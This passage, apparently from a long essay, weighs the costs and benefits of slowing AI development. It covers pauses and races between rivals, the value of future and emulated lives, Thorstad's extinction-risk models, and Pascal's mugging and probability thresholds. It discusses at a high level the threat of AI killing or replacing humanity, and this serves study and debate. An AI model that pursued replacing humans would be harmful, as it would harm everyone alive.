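A year's delay will achieve almost nothing if nobody does useful safety work during it, and it can make things worse if a rival keeps going. Suppose there is an even chance that a rival ignores the delay, launches on schedule and takes less care, which raises the risk by 1 percentage point. The benefits of AI then arrive on time, so the delay costs 31 million lives only if it holds. But to offset the added risk in the cases where it fails, the delay has to lower the risk by 1.37 points when it holds, instead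 of 0.37.

### Waiting for information

A delay may also reveal whether the technology is safe. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a society that learns about a technology's dangers over time, so it should adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. Jones summarises their result as showing that when a technology has large costs and large benefits, it can be best to delay adoption if the costs are somewhat irreversible.

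Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 90% chance of halving deaths, and five years of testing will show which is true. Launching now would kill 830 million people on average. Waiting would mean 155 million more deaths if the system is safe, or about 140 million on average. Waiting also keeps open the option to launch later. Both extinction and the deaths during the wait are irreversible, so irreversibility favours waiting only because extinction would kill so many more people.

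The whole advantage comes from the tests. If five years of testing revealed nothing, 140 million people would die during the wait and it would save no one. Bostrom's model assumes less helpful tests, which can usually identify a terrible system but cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. In one scenario, such tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lower the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, they shorten the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but raise the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because good results make people willing to launch sooner. It would be better to make the launch depend on the results than to fix the delay in advance, since a fixed delay would be too long for a safe system and too short for a dangerous one.

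### Rivals and the case against regulation

The law professor John McGinnis argued against banning AI in *Accelerating AI* (2010) because he thought governments would want the technology for military reasons and could not verify that other countries had given it up. He favoured funding research on making AI friendly to humans instead. Verification may be easier now than it seemed then, because training the most capable systems requires enormous data centres. But during a long ban, much smaller computers might become powerful enough, and inspectors could not find them all.

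A large danger may not stop a race either. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe would harm all competitors equally no matter who launches AI first, so the potential loss doesn't affect how fast they choose to go. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, countries may pause out of self-interest if they think losing control of AI would be harmful enough, although a country that is behind may still race to overtake a careful leader. Fear of a catastrophe gives a country reason to pause only if its own restraint would make the catastrophe less likely.

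Some opponents of a slowdown also reject the idea that extinction deserves special treatment. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* traces that idea to *Astronomical Waste* and argues for judging AI with the standard tools used for housing, medicine or war. But those tools do not necessarily weigh against a slowdown, since the break-even calculation above can support one even though it counts only present lives.

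Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and make people less willing to pause later. An exemption for national security could move AI development into secret military programmes. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might advance explosively once the pause ended. A temporary ban could also become permanent, especially under a powerful international authority. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, want a global ban with no end date, so for them a lasting ban would be an advantage.

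These dangers are smaller if the leading developer pauses, using part of its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. But Bostrom estimates that this lead is now only a few months. For a longer pause, he suggests that the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs temporarily, with inspectors checking that the biggest AI centres are idle. If the agreement let companies keep using existing models in smaller centres, those models could still help design drugs, and fewer people would die because of the pause.

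## What would be lost: present lives, future people and replacement by emulations

The size of the loss, L, depends mostly on who counts. The worked example included only the 340 million people living in the United States. Counting all 8.3 billion people alive makes the loss 24 times as large, and counting future people can make it millions of times larger again. Emulations make the question harder because most future people might be emulations, and emulations might also outlive us.

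### Counting future people

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with a war that kills everyone. According to David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, Parfit thought the second war would be many times worse. If only present people count, this is false, because the second war kills only about 1% more people (8.3 billion rather than 8.2 billion). But the 83 million survivors of the first war could rebuild over several centuries, and their descendants might live on Earth for as long as it stays habitable. The second war prevents all of those lives and ends every art, science and culture.

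Nick Bostrom estimated the number of possible future lives in a 2013 article. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ lives. Bostrom called this conservative because it leaves out space travel and software minds. His figure with both is 10⁵⁴ years of life. It assumes that our descendants settle the reachable universe, that they use its matter and energy mainly to run computers, and that most minds are emulations. Counting those years as part of the loss also requires assuming that a year of an emulation's life is worth as much as a year of a human's. With biological people instead of emulations, Bostrom's figure is 10³⁴ years, which is smaller by a factor of 10²⁰. Both figures are estimates of how much life the universe could support, not forecasts of how much it will.

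The table applies these figures to the $30 billion programme, at $10 million per life and 100 years per future life.

| Who counts | Lives at stake | Break-even risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Americans alive today | 340 million | 1 in 113,000 |
| Everyone alive today | 8.3 billion | 1 in 2.8 million |
| A billion people at a time on Earth for a billion years | 10¹⁶ | 1 in 3 trillion |
| Biological people across the reachable universe | 10³² | 1 in 3 × 10²⁸ |
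| Emulations across the reachable universe | 10⁵² | 1 in 3 × 10⁴⁸ |

In the last three rows, almost any measure that helps at all would be worth its cost. The argument then depends on whether these lives should count and how likely they are to exist.

### Whether failing to create people is a loss

A couple who decide not to have a child do not harm the child, because no child exists. Some philosophers apply the same reasoning to extinction. They argue that the deaths in Parfit's second war are terrible, but that the absence of later generations is no further harm, since nobody exists to suffer it. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* considers the view that "making happy people" has no value, or much less than making existing people happy.

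This view is hard to apply consistently. If creating a happy person counts for nothing, creating a miserable one should presumably count for nothing too, yet nearly everyone thinks it would be wrong to have a child who was certain to live in agony. Anyone who treats the two cases differently has to explain why future suffering matters and future happiness does not. The view also has trouble with policies that affect who is born. Suppose a government buries waste that will poison people in 300 years. Because the policy changes where people work and whom they meet, the people alive by then would never have existed without it. A strict version of the view therefore implies that the policy harms none of its victims, which few people can accept.

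One compromise is to give future people less weight than present ones, but a moderate discount changes little if 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake. Each would have to count for less than a millionth of a present life before the 8.3 billion people alive today mattered more. Someone who wants present people to dominate the calculation therefore has to give future lives almost no weight or show that far fewer are at stake.

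Extinction might also be bad for reasons other than lost happiness. According to Fanciullo's *Why prevent human extinction?*, several theorists have argued that humanity's existence is valuable in itself. Someone who sees no value in creating happy people could therefore still agree with Parfit that the second war would be much worse than the first. But it is very hard to say how much worse, and the value of a statistical life does not help us estimate it.

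### Whether the future would be good

Counting future lives as part of the loss also assumes that those lives would be good on balance. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) defend this assumption in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They extrapolate from the welfare of people and animals today, but rely more on the idea that our descendants will probably want sentient beings to do well and will have far more power to help them.

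Pilz, Bergman and colleagues reply that preventing extinction could do more harm than good on average. One reason is that someone in 1921 could have correctly predicted a century of moral progress without foreseeing how many animals people would raise in factory farms. Software minds might be even easier to neglect, because nobody would see them suffer and an owner could copy a miserable one as easily as a happy one.

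Even a fairly small chance of a terrible future can cancel the expected value of a good one. If the future has a 10% chance of being terrible and a 90% chance of being good, its expected value is zero when the terrible future is nine times as bad as the good one is good. If the chance of a terrible future is 30%, it only has to be about 2.3 times as bad.

Some critics go further and deny that any amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. They point out that simply adding up happiness and subtracting suffering has the repugnant consequence that even a perfect world is worse than some world where billions of people live in torment, as long as the second world also contains enough people whose lives are barely worth living. But the critics' view also has a repugnant consequence, since it implies that a trillion happy people and one person in torment are worse than an empty universe.

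Even people who expect the future to be bad have strong reasons not to cause extinction. It would kill billions of people who want to live, and a pessimistic forecast of the next million years could easily be wrong. Both are reasons to improve the future instead, for example by protecting software minds from abuse. But if the forecast is right, future people add little or nothing to the case for preventing extinction, which then has to depend on the people alive now.

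### Thorstad's model

Thorstad accepts that future people count and that their lives would be good. His objection is that people who think extinction is likely should also expect fewer future people. In the simple model he takes from Toby Ord, each century of human life has the same value v, and each century carries the same risk r of extinction, after which there is nothing of value. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the future is worth

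v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r) ÷ r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose a measure removes a share f of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. If humanity survives, it gets this century, worth v, and the rest of the future, worth v(1 − r) ÷ r. Together these are worth v ÷ r, so the measure is worth

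f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v.

The level of risk cancels out. If f is 10%, the measure cuts the risk by a tenth. A risk of 20% falls to 18%, which adds 2 percentage points to the chance of surviving, and survival is worth five centuries. If the risk is 1%, the measure adds only 0.1 points, but survival is worth 100 centuries. In both cases, the measure is worth a tenth of a century.

A higher risk makes mitigation more valuable when the danger comes only once, but in this model it returns every century. A society that avoids extinction this century at a 20% risk faces another 20% risk in the next, and can expect to last only about four more centuries. A higher lasting risk therefore leaves less future to save. If a measure lowers the risk by a fixed amount instead of a fixed share, it is less valuable when the lasting risk is high. A reduction of one percentage point is worth half a century if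 the lasting risk is 2%, but a twentieth of a century if it is 20%.

A tenth of a century is still a great deal. With 8.3 billion people alive at any time, it amounts to 83 billion years of life, about as many as two billion people alive today have left. The $30 billion programme would be excellent value if it removed a tenth of the risk. Under the model, however, its benefits are not so large that nothing else could compete with them. Multiplying the 2-point reduction by Bostrom's ten million centuries would give 200,000 centuries, two million times too many.

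The result depends on all centuries being equally valuable. Thorstad also considers futures in which the Nth century is worth N, N² or N³ times as much as this one, perhaps because people settle more planets. The table gives the value of removing 10% of this century's risk, as a multiple of this century's value.

| How the value of a century grows | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
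|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| In proportion to N | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| In proportion to N² | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| In proportion to N³ | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

Growth in value over time makes mitigation more valuable at every level of risk, but it adds least when the risk is high. Without growth, even a measure that cut the risk in every future century from 20% to 18% would add only five-ninths of one century's value.

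Emulations could make the growth much faster than in any of these cases, because people can copy software in minutes. If copying made every century after this one a thousand times as valuable, lowering a 20% risk to 18% would be worth as much as 80 centuries like this one, instead of a tenth of one. So Thorstad's argument is much weaker for anyone who expects huge populations of emulations and thinks their lives count.

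### The time of perils

The main reply to Thorstad is that the risk will not stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought civilisations might pass through a "time of perils", in which they can destroy themselves but have not yet learned how to avoid it. If the danger ends soon, surviving this century is worth far more than if the risk stays high.

Thorstad illustrates this with two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first has a 64% chance of surviving to enjoy a long life and should do a great deal to improve those odds. The second has almost no chance of surviving the year, whatever happens today, and might as well enjoy the time left.

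In his model, the risk is r for N centuries and then falls to a lower level, r′. Removing a share f of this century's risk is worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − r′) ÷ r′.

The first part is at most f × v. The second is the added chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future. The table shows the total for a 10% reduction when the risk is 20% during the time of perils.

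| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 centuries | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

(Thorstad's text gives 160 centuries for a later risk of 0.1%, but his formula and table give 16.) Mitigation is extremely valuable only if the time of perils is short and the later risk is very low.

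Thorstad finds three arguments for such a fall in risk unconvincing. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but they do not explain how wisdom would make extinction hundreds of times less likely. More international unity would help, since governments would care about everyone's safety instead of only their own citizens'. But India and China each contain more than 15% of the world's population, so even a world government would have less than seven times as many people to protect as either country does.

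The second argument comes from a 2020 economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. In the model, richer societies gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they move workers into safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad objects that the model links risk to consumption, whereas the dangers that worry people most come from new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a device that deflects asteroids from the Earth could steer one towards it. Aschenbrenner's result also depends on societies spending the best amount on safety, which is unlikely when most of the benefit goes to other countries and later generations.

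The last argument is that humanity will be safe once it has settled other planets. Settlement would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks at 1 in 10,000 per century, compared with 1 in 6 for all risks combined. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop an AI able to take over Earth.

He sets aside a fourth possibility that matters more for this subject, which is that advanced AI will itself end the time of perils. An AI that reliably did what people wanted might prevent wars and stop anyone from releasing an engineered disease. Someone who thinks AI is powerful enough to kill everyone should take seriously the idea that it would also be powerful enough to protect them. The century in which people built it would be extremely dangerous, but later ones could be very safe. If the risk were 20% this century and 0.1% in each century afterward,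 removing a tenth of this century's risk would be worth 20 centuries.

The hypothesis can also affect the result even if it is unlikely. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the perils last two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01% per century, and a 99% chance that it stays at 20% per century. On average, removing 10% of this century's risk is then worth 1.7 centuries, 17 times the value without the hypothesis. Thorstad would therefore have to show that a safer future is very unlikely, not just that the arguments for it are inconclusive. He could answer that a hopeful story, like the laser array, needs evidence before it deserves even a 1% probability. But past declines in other dangers, such as smallpox, are some evidence that people can reduce a risk and keep it low.

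In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán extends the model by measuring time in years and varying how long a measure keeps working. One example is a measure that removes 0.01% of the risk for five years. If risk and value stay constant, it is worth about as much as four hours of the world's present life. With a time of perils it is worth about three days, and if value also grows linearly, about 11 months. With cubic growth it is worth about 55,000 years. Adding a second dangerous period lowers the results by only about a fifth. The results therefore depend much more on how valuable the future becomes than on whether humanity faces one dangerous period or two. Muñoz Morán suspects that few measures last more than 50 years, since later governments can undo them.

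### Corrections to published estimates

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) applies similar reasoning to particular estimates. Bostrom claimed that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives, because 10¹⁶ expected future lives × 10⁻⁸ is 10⁸. The calculation treats the risk over a billion years as though one generation could change it. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to stay below about 2 in a million per century, roughly 100,000 times lower than the 15% to 20% that many longtermists give for this century. If the risk stayed at 1% per century, the expected number of future people would be about 10¹¹ rather than 10¹⁶, and at 20% about four billion.

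A second mistake is to ignore the other ways humanity could die out. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost-effectiveness of a $250 billion programme that removes 1% of the risk from biological catastrophes. They assumed that Earth's population would stay at ten billion for the next million years unless such a catastrophe wiped it out. The cost per year of life saved was between 13 cents and $5 in their most favourable model, and up to $1,600 in the least favourable. Thorstad assumes a total extinction risk of 20% per century and a programme that works for only one century. The cost then rises to between $250 and $1,000 in the most favourable model, and between $60,000 and $3.1 million in the least favourable.

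The programme then looks less cost-effective than the best global health charities, which save a year of life for about $100. But governments routinely pay far more than that. If a statistical life is worth $10 million and the average person has 40 years left, a year of life is worth $250,000. By that standard, the programme still passes easily in the first model and sometimes in the other.

The third mistake is to assume that people will fill whatever space they have. Will MacAskill has suggested that 5 × 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth, but birth rates are falling. Women now have about 2.3 children each, down from more than five in 1965, and for decades the average in most rich countries has been too low to maintain the population. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if the world average settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe.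 At 1.8, the total is about 30 billion. Counting 30 billion future people would make the loss from extinction less than five times as large as counting only the people alive today.

Fertility could recover, and nobody can predict it for thousands of years. But slower growth weakens the case for reducing extinction risk even in very optimistic futures. Christian Tarsney modelled a civilisation that, after a thousand years, spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light. In his example, spending to reduce extinction risk does more good than spending on global health if the risk is below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad assumes instead that each colony takes a thousand years to fill up before anyone moves on to the next star. The risk then has to be below about 0.15% per century.

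Falling birth rates are a good reason to doubt that there will be huge numbers of biological people, but Thorstad notes that software minds might behave differently, because their makers could give them a desire to expand. Birth rates are therefore a much weaker reason to doubt that there will be huge numbers of emulations, so the largest estimates of what would be lost depend on minds that might replace us.

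### Counting only present people

If only people alive today count, Thorstad's argument no longer applies, because nobody now alive will face the dangers of later centuries. Removing a share f of an extinction risk r then saves f × r × 8.3 billion lives in expectation. Removing 10% of a 20% risk saves 166 million, and removing 10% of a 1% risk saves 8.3 million. On this view, the case for mitigation is therefore stronger if extinction is more likely.

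Most of the cheap measures would still be justified without counting future people. The case for the $30 billion programme in the worked example counted only living Americans, as did the $517 billion benefit that Shulman and Thornley found for their package. Newberry's figure of $31,600 per life saved by the asteroid search also covered present people. Thorstad agrees that benefits to people alive today might be enough to justify some measures, and his models do little to weaken that case.

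If only people now alive count, very expensive measures against extinction are no longer justified, and preventing extinction no longer matters more than everything else. *Astronomical Waste* allowed a delay of more than ten million years for a one-percentage-point reduction in risk, but everyone now alive would die during that delay. Priorities among disasters also change, because Parfit's war that kills 99% of people becomes almost as bad as the one that kills everyone. A refuge from which a few thousand survivors could rebuild civilisation would be worth barely more than the lives of those survivors.

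### Emulations as successors

Hanson sees a world of emulations as a continuation of humanity, calling them "your descendants" in *The Age of Em* and expecting most of them to find it good to be an emulation. Baum writes in Scientific American that the book presents them as a worthy replacement for humans because they would be smarter, more rational and generally more successful. Emulations would also want much the same things as humans do. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson told Horgan that they would inherit their desires from the human brain, even where those desires no longer served a purpose.

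Replacement by emulations is easier to defend than replacement by an AI system that pursued some unrelated goal. An emulation might remember a childhood, love its friends and enjoy music. Someone who thinks minds matter whatever hardware they run on could reasonably care as much about emulated grandchildren as about biological ones.

The case for replacement is weaker if it depends on the successor's success. Faggella's later interview, *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, presents Hanson's warning that humanity is losing its ability to adapt, and that a more adaptive successor will probably replace the present world order. But viruses also adapt well, and nobody would want to be replaced by one. Emulations' reports that they enjoy their lives would also be hard to trust if employers chose which copies to keep running, because employers might not keep a copy that complained.

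The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), objects that Hanson claims to avoid the philosophy of mind but assumes throughout that emulations are as human as anyone else. His evidence is that Hanson's book has almost nothing about the lives of biological humans. Hanson replied on Econlib that very little happens to them during the period the book covers. They may matter little to the economy in that period, but in some versions of the scenario they die.

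### Whether emulations would be conscious

Baum mainly worries that emulations might have no experiences. They could run a productive civilisation in which nobody felt anything, and everything that makes life worth living would be gone. Caplan argues on Econlib that choosing such a world over the present one "could well be the greatest normative error ever made".

Nobody can observe another person's feelings directly, and Caplan points out that many things express feelings without having any. A diary can describe grief better than most people can, but nobody thinks the diary is sad. So an emulation's claim to be conscious would prove very little. A faithful copy would make that claim whether or not it was true, because the original person would have made it.

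Caplan's examples are less convincing against emulations than against chatbots. A diary preserves what someone wrote, but none of the brain processes that produced it. An emulation reproduces those processes. If they are what makes people conscious, an emulation would be conscious for the same reason.

*Can artificial intelligence be conscious* summarises the philosopher David Chalmers's well-known argument that emulations would be conscious. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with digital parts that send exactly the same signals, so your behaviour never changes. If consciousness requires living cells, either it disappears suddenly when the surgeons replace one particular neuron, or it fades while you go on insisting that everything looks as bright as before. Both seem unlikely, so Chalmers concludes that your consciousness would survive.

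The fading qualia argument may not apply to ordinary computers. In a discussion of Mogensen's *How to resist the fading qualia argument*, one reader accepts that artificial neurons could preserve consciousness but notes that a simulation on today's computers lacks a brain's causal structure. An artificial neuron would physically pass signals to its neighbours, whereas a processor calculates what the signals would have been. *Only what is alive can be conscious* reports an objection about time. An algorithm is the same whether its steps are a microsecond or a million years apart, but a living brain must work continuously to stay alive, and experience seems to flow without gaps. It is not obvious that either difference matters, but no experiment can yet show that neither does.

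### The expected loss if emulations replace us

Suppose emulations replace humanity, and someone thinks their lives would fully make up for the future human lives that extinction prevented, but only if the emulations are conscious. This person puts a 20% chance on their having no experiences. If F is the value of those future human lives, there is an 80% chance that none of it is lost and a 20% chance that all of it is, so the expected loss is 0.2 × F.

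The 8.3 billion people alive today die in either case. Equally happy newcomers would not make up for the murder of a village's residents, and the same is true of a planet. The table adds these deaths to the loss of future people, for which it uses Geruso and Spears's upper figure of about 30 billion future births.

| | If emulations are conscious (80%) | If they are not (20%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
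| Counting only people alive today | 8.3 billion lives | 8.3 billion | 8.3 billion |
| Counting 30 billion future people as well | 8.3 billion | 38.3 billion | 14.3 billion |

The 20% doubt raises the expected loss from 8.3 to 14.3 billion lives. With 10¹⁶ future people, the expected loss would be 2 × 10¹⁵ lives, about 240,000 times the number of people alive and a fifth of the loss if humanity died out and left no successors. Someone who expects an enormous number of future people should therefore be almost as worried about replacement as about ordinary extinction, even if they are fairly confident that emulations would be conscious.

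The doubt does not affect the first row, because people who see no value in creating happy people cannot count happy emulations as compensation for the dead. For them, replacement is as bad as any other extinction.

Changing either of two assumptions greatly affects the result. First, emulations might be conscious and miserable. With a 70% chance of good lives, a 20% chance of no experience and a 10% chance of lives as bad as human lives would have been good, the expected loss of future value rises from 0.2 × F to 0.4 × F. Second, there might be many more emulations than there would have been humans. If a future of conscious emulations were worth more than 1.25 × F, an 80% chance of it would be worth more than a guaranteed human future. With 10⁵⁴ years of life possible, that condition is easy to meet, and the calculation would favour replacement even after subtracting the 8.3 billion deaths.

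A civilisation could avoid those deaths and still have nearly all of the emulations, because biological humans need very little of the matter and energy that Bostrom's figure assumes. Keeping the humans would sacrifice almost nothing if the emulations turned out to be conscious, and if they did not, there would still be someone to enjoy the future.

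## Very small probabilities and whether to maximise expected value

The last premise of the argument for mitigation is that we should take a measure when its expected benefit exceeds its cost. Few people object to this rule for sprinklers or asteroid searches, but many find one of its consequences absurd. However unlikely a gamble is to succeed, the rule favours it over a certain but modest good if the possible benefit is large enough. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and some critics think the case for reducing AI risk depends on it.

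### Pascal's mugging

In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as believers because any chance of infinite happiness outweighs a finite sacrifice. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, reached a similar conclusion using only finite values, so the problem doesn't depend on the paradoxes that infinite values cause. A stranger threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless he is given five dollars. The arrows denote repeated powers. Even with one arrow fewer, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of powers, 3^(3^(3^…)), about 7.6 trillion threes high.

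The stranger is almost certainly lying. But under one standard formal version of Occam's razor, a hypothesis becomes half as probable with each extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes it. A very short program can produce a gigantic number, so the number of threatened victims can grow much faster than the probability of the threat shrinks. Yudkowsky wanted to know how to design an AI system that would not give in to such threats. He said he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay, and he left the puzzle unsolved.

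*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns the threat into an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. The wallet's contents are worth one happy day to Pascal, and he puts the chance that the mugger can and will repay him at 1 in 10 quadrillion, so a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would make the deal exactly fair. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which has an expected value of 100 happy days, and Pascal hands over his wallet.

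The mugger can always win if Pascal settles on a probability first. If the wallet is worth c and the probability is p, any promise of more than c ÷ p is worth accepting, and if value has no upper limit, the mugger can always promise enough. Pascal has a better defence earlier in the dialogue, when the mugger offers only money. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger would repay ten times the wallet's contents at 1 in 1,000, but the chance that he would repay 2,000 times the contents much lower. If the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows, a bigger promise is never more attractive.

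Hanson suggested a reason why the probability should fall that fast. Very few people can decide the fate of N others, so the chance that a particular stranger can do so should be roughly 1 in N. But someone who followed this rule strictly would have to reject excellent evidence. Even if people alive today could affect 10³⁰ future lives, hardly any observation could overcome an initial probability of 1 in 10³⁰.

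Another reply is that the stranger is just as likely to kill everyone if you pay as if you don't. This works only if the two probabilities are exactly equal. With 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake, even a difference in the hundredth decimal place would determine whether paying has the higher expected value, and the stranger's words are at least slight evidence about which outcome is more likely.

### Whether the case for AI safety is a mugging

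In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews attended a conference at Google on effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. When he questioned the focus on AI, the common response was that even a "very, very, very small likelihood" of reducing the risk mattered more than global poverty, because 10⁵² future people might depend on it. *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021) quotes this account from his article.

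Matthews objected that nobody can tell how small the chance is that a donation will prevent extinction. If giving $1,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, lowers the probability of extinction by 10⁻¹⁷, it saves 10³⁵ lives on average. If the reduction is actually about 10⁻⁶⁶, it saves practically none.

Alexander (2015), in *Stop Adding Zeroes*, replied that 10⁻⁶⁶ is not a believable estimate of anything of this kind. For comparison, he multiplied the probabilities that a tornado snatches up a researcher about to switch on a dangerous AI, a meteorite hits the researcher in mid-air, terrorists blow up the building he lands on, an election between Trump and Sanders ends in a tie, and the researcher has won the lottery twice. He got 10⁻⁶⁵, ten times higher than Matthews's figure for the donation.

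This is a good argument against 10⁻⁶⁶, but it doesn't support 10⁻¹⁷. In the worked example, a $30 billion programme lowers the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, so a $1,000 donation's share of that reduction is about 1 in 30 billion. That share is worth $113,000 even if only living Americans count. At 10⁻¹⁷, the same donation would be worth about 83 cents even if everyone alive counted, so only the 10⁵² future people could make it worth its cost. The case for AI safety resembles the mugging only when it needs enormous numbers of future people to make up for a tiny probability.

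MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015) rejected the comparison on these grounds. The institute based its case on the belief that catastrophe from misaligned AI was highly probable if nobody acted to avert it. Yudkowsky's *The Pascal's wager fallacy fallacy* (2009) had already criticised people who dismiss an argument because it resembles Pascal's wager without checking whether the probability is small.

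But claiming that the probability is large isn't enough. *Pascal's Wager Is Defined by Low Probabilities Not by Large Payoffs*, an online discussion named after another of Yudkowsky's remarks, includes the objection that a probability that is much too high can mislead someone just as badly. If a mugger persuaded Pascal that there was a 1 in 2,000 chance the mugger had magical powers, he would need to promise far less.

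People really did make the argument Matthews described; in a comment on Carey's *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, another person at the conference reported hearing it too. Carey argued that people who are deeply unsure whether AI is dangerous should put the probability nearer to 50% than to 10⁻⁵⁰. This is reasonable for the claim that AI could be dangerous, but nobody should put the probability that a $1,000 donation will prevent extinction anywhere near 50%.

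In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) looks back on this early scepticism and accepts that mainstream institutions were poor at predicting how fast AI would develop. Rapid progress makes a substantial risk more believable, but it is much weaker evidence that a safety programme would remove a particular share of that risk.

### Which probability has to be large enough

One approach is to ignore any probability below some threshold. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of 1 in 10,000. This was roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die in the next day, a risk such men did not worry about. The mathematician Condorcet preferred about 1 in 145,000. The philosopher Bradley Monton, who recently defended this approach, sets his own threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. The table compares these thresholds with several probabilities from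 the worked example.

| Probability | Size | Above Buffon's threshold | Above Condorcet's | Above Monton's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction occurs | 1 in 100 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The $30 billion programme prevents it | 1 in 1,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The programme prevents it, at break-even | 1 in 113,000 | No | Yes | Yes |
| One American's $88 prevents it | 1 in 340 billion | No | No | Yes |
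| One cent prevents it | 1 in 3 quadrillion | No | No | No |

A 1% risk is above every threshold. A programme that only just breaks even falls below Buffon's threshold, and any individual's contribution falls far below it. Under Monton's threshold, someone could give a dollar but not a cent, even though the programme's budget is made up of three trillion cents.

Voting raises the same problem. Carey quotes an estimate by Rob Wiblin, another speaker at the conference, that a volunteer in an American presidential campaign has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10 million chance of changing the result. These chances fall below Buffon's threshold, so if every volunteer applied it, nobody would campaign. Wiblin had never heard anyone reject campaigning merely because it offers a small chance of a large payoff. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* also compares work on existential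 risk to voting.

Seat belts are a similar case. Roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so a ten-mile trip has about a 1 in 10 million chance of killing the driver. If a belt halves that, wearing it on one trip has a 1 in 20 million chance of saving the driver's life. Someone who ignored chances this small would never wear a belt, and over 50,000 trips would accept an extra 1 in 400 chance of death.

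Greaves and Will MacAskill use the example of seat belts and helmets to argue that acting on a one-in-a-million chance is not necessarily fanatical. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* objects that drivers wear belts to reduce their overall risk, which is not tiny. So the example does not show that people should make large sacrifices for a single one-in-a-million chance of an enormous benefit.

The objection is correct, but it strengthens the case for the $30 billion programme. Small contributions to the programme add up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing extinction, just as small reductions in risk add up over a lifetime of driving. But if Pascal met a million muggers like Bostrom's and paid them all, the chance that any of them would keep his promise would be only 1 in 10 billion. It is therefore more reasonable to apply a probability threshold to what a group could achieve together than to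 each person's share.

### Ignoring small probabilities

The idea of ignoring probabilities below a threshold comes from a puzzle about a coin game. You toss a coin until it lands heads, and you win $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the expected winnings (½ × $2, ¼ × $4, ⅛ × $8), so the expected winnings are infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay even $100 to play. In 1714 Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very small probabilities as zero. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Monton calls this Nicolausian discounting and argues that people who maximise expected utility in such games will in all likelihood end up needlessly "poor and on death's door".

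The simplest version of the rule has a serious flaw, because one can divide any risk into parts that are all below the threshold. A 1% risk of extinction over a century is about a 1 in 3.7 million risk each day, so someone who applied Buffon's threshold to each day separately would ignore the whole risk. Buffon's own example has the same problem. A 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each day adds up to about 3.6% over a year, and people buy life insurance against smaller risks. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that any rule for ignoring improbable possibilities depends on how one divides them up.

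*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) formulates a better version, which it calls tail discounting. One ranks all the outcomes from worst to best, instead of considering each separately, and ignores the most extreme at each end except to break ties. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, one ignores the worst 0.01% of the possibilities and the best 0.01%. Dividing extinction into separate outcomes by day makes no difference, because those outcomes are all at the bottom of the ranking and have a combined probability of 1%.

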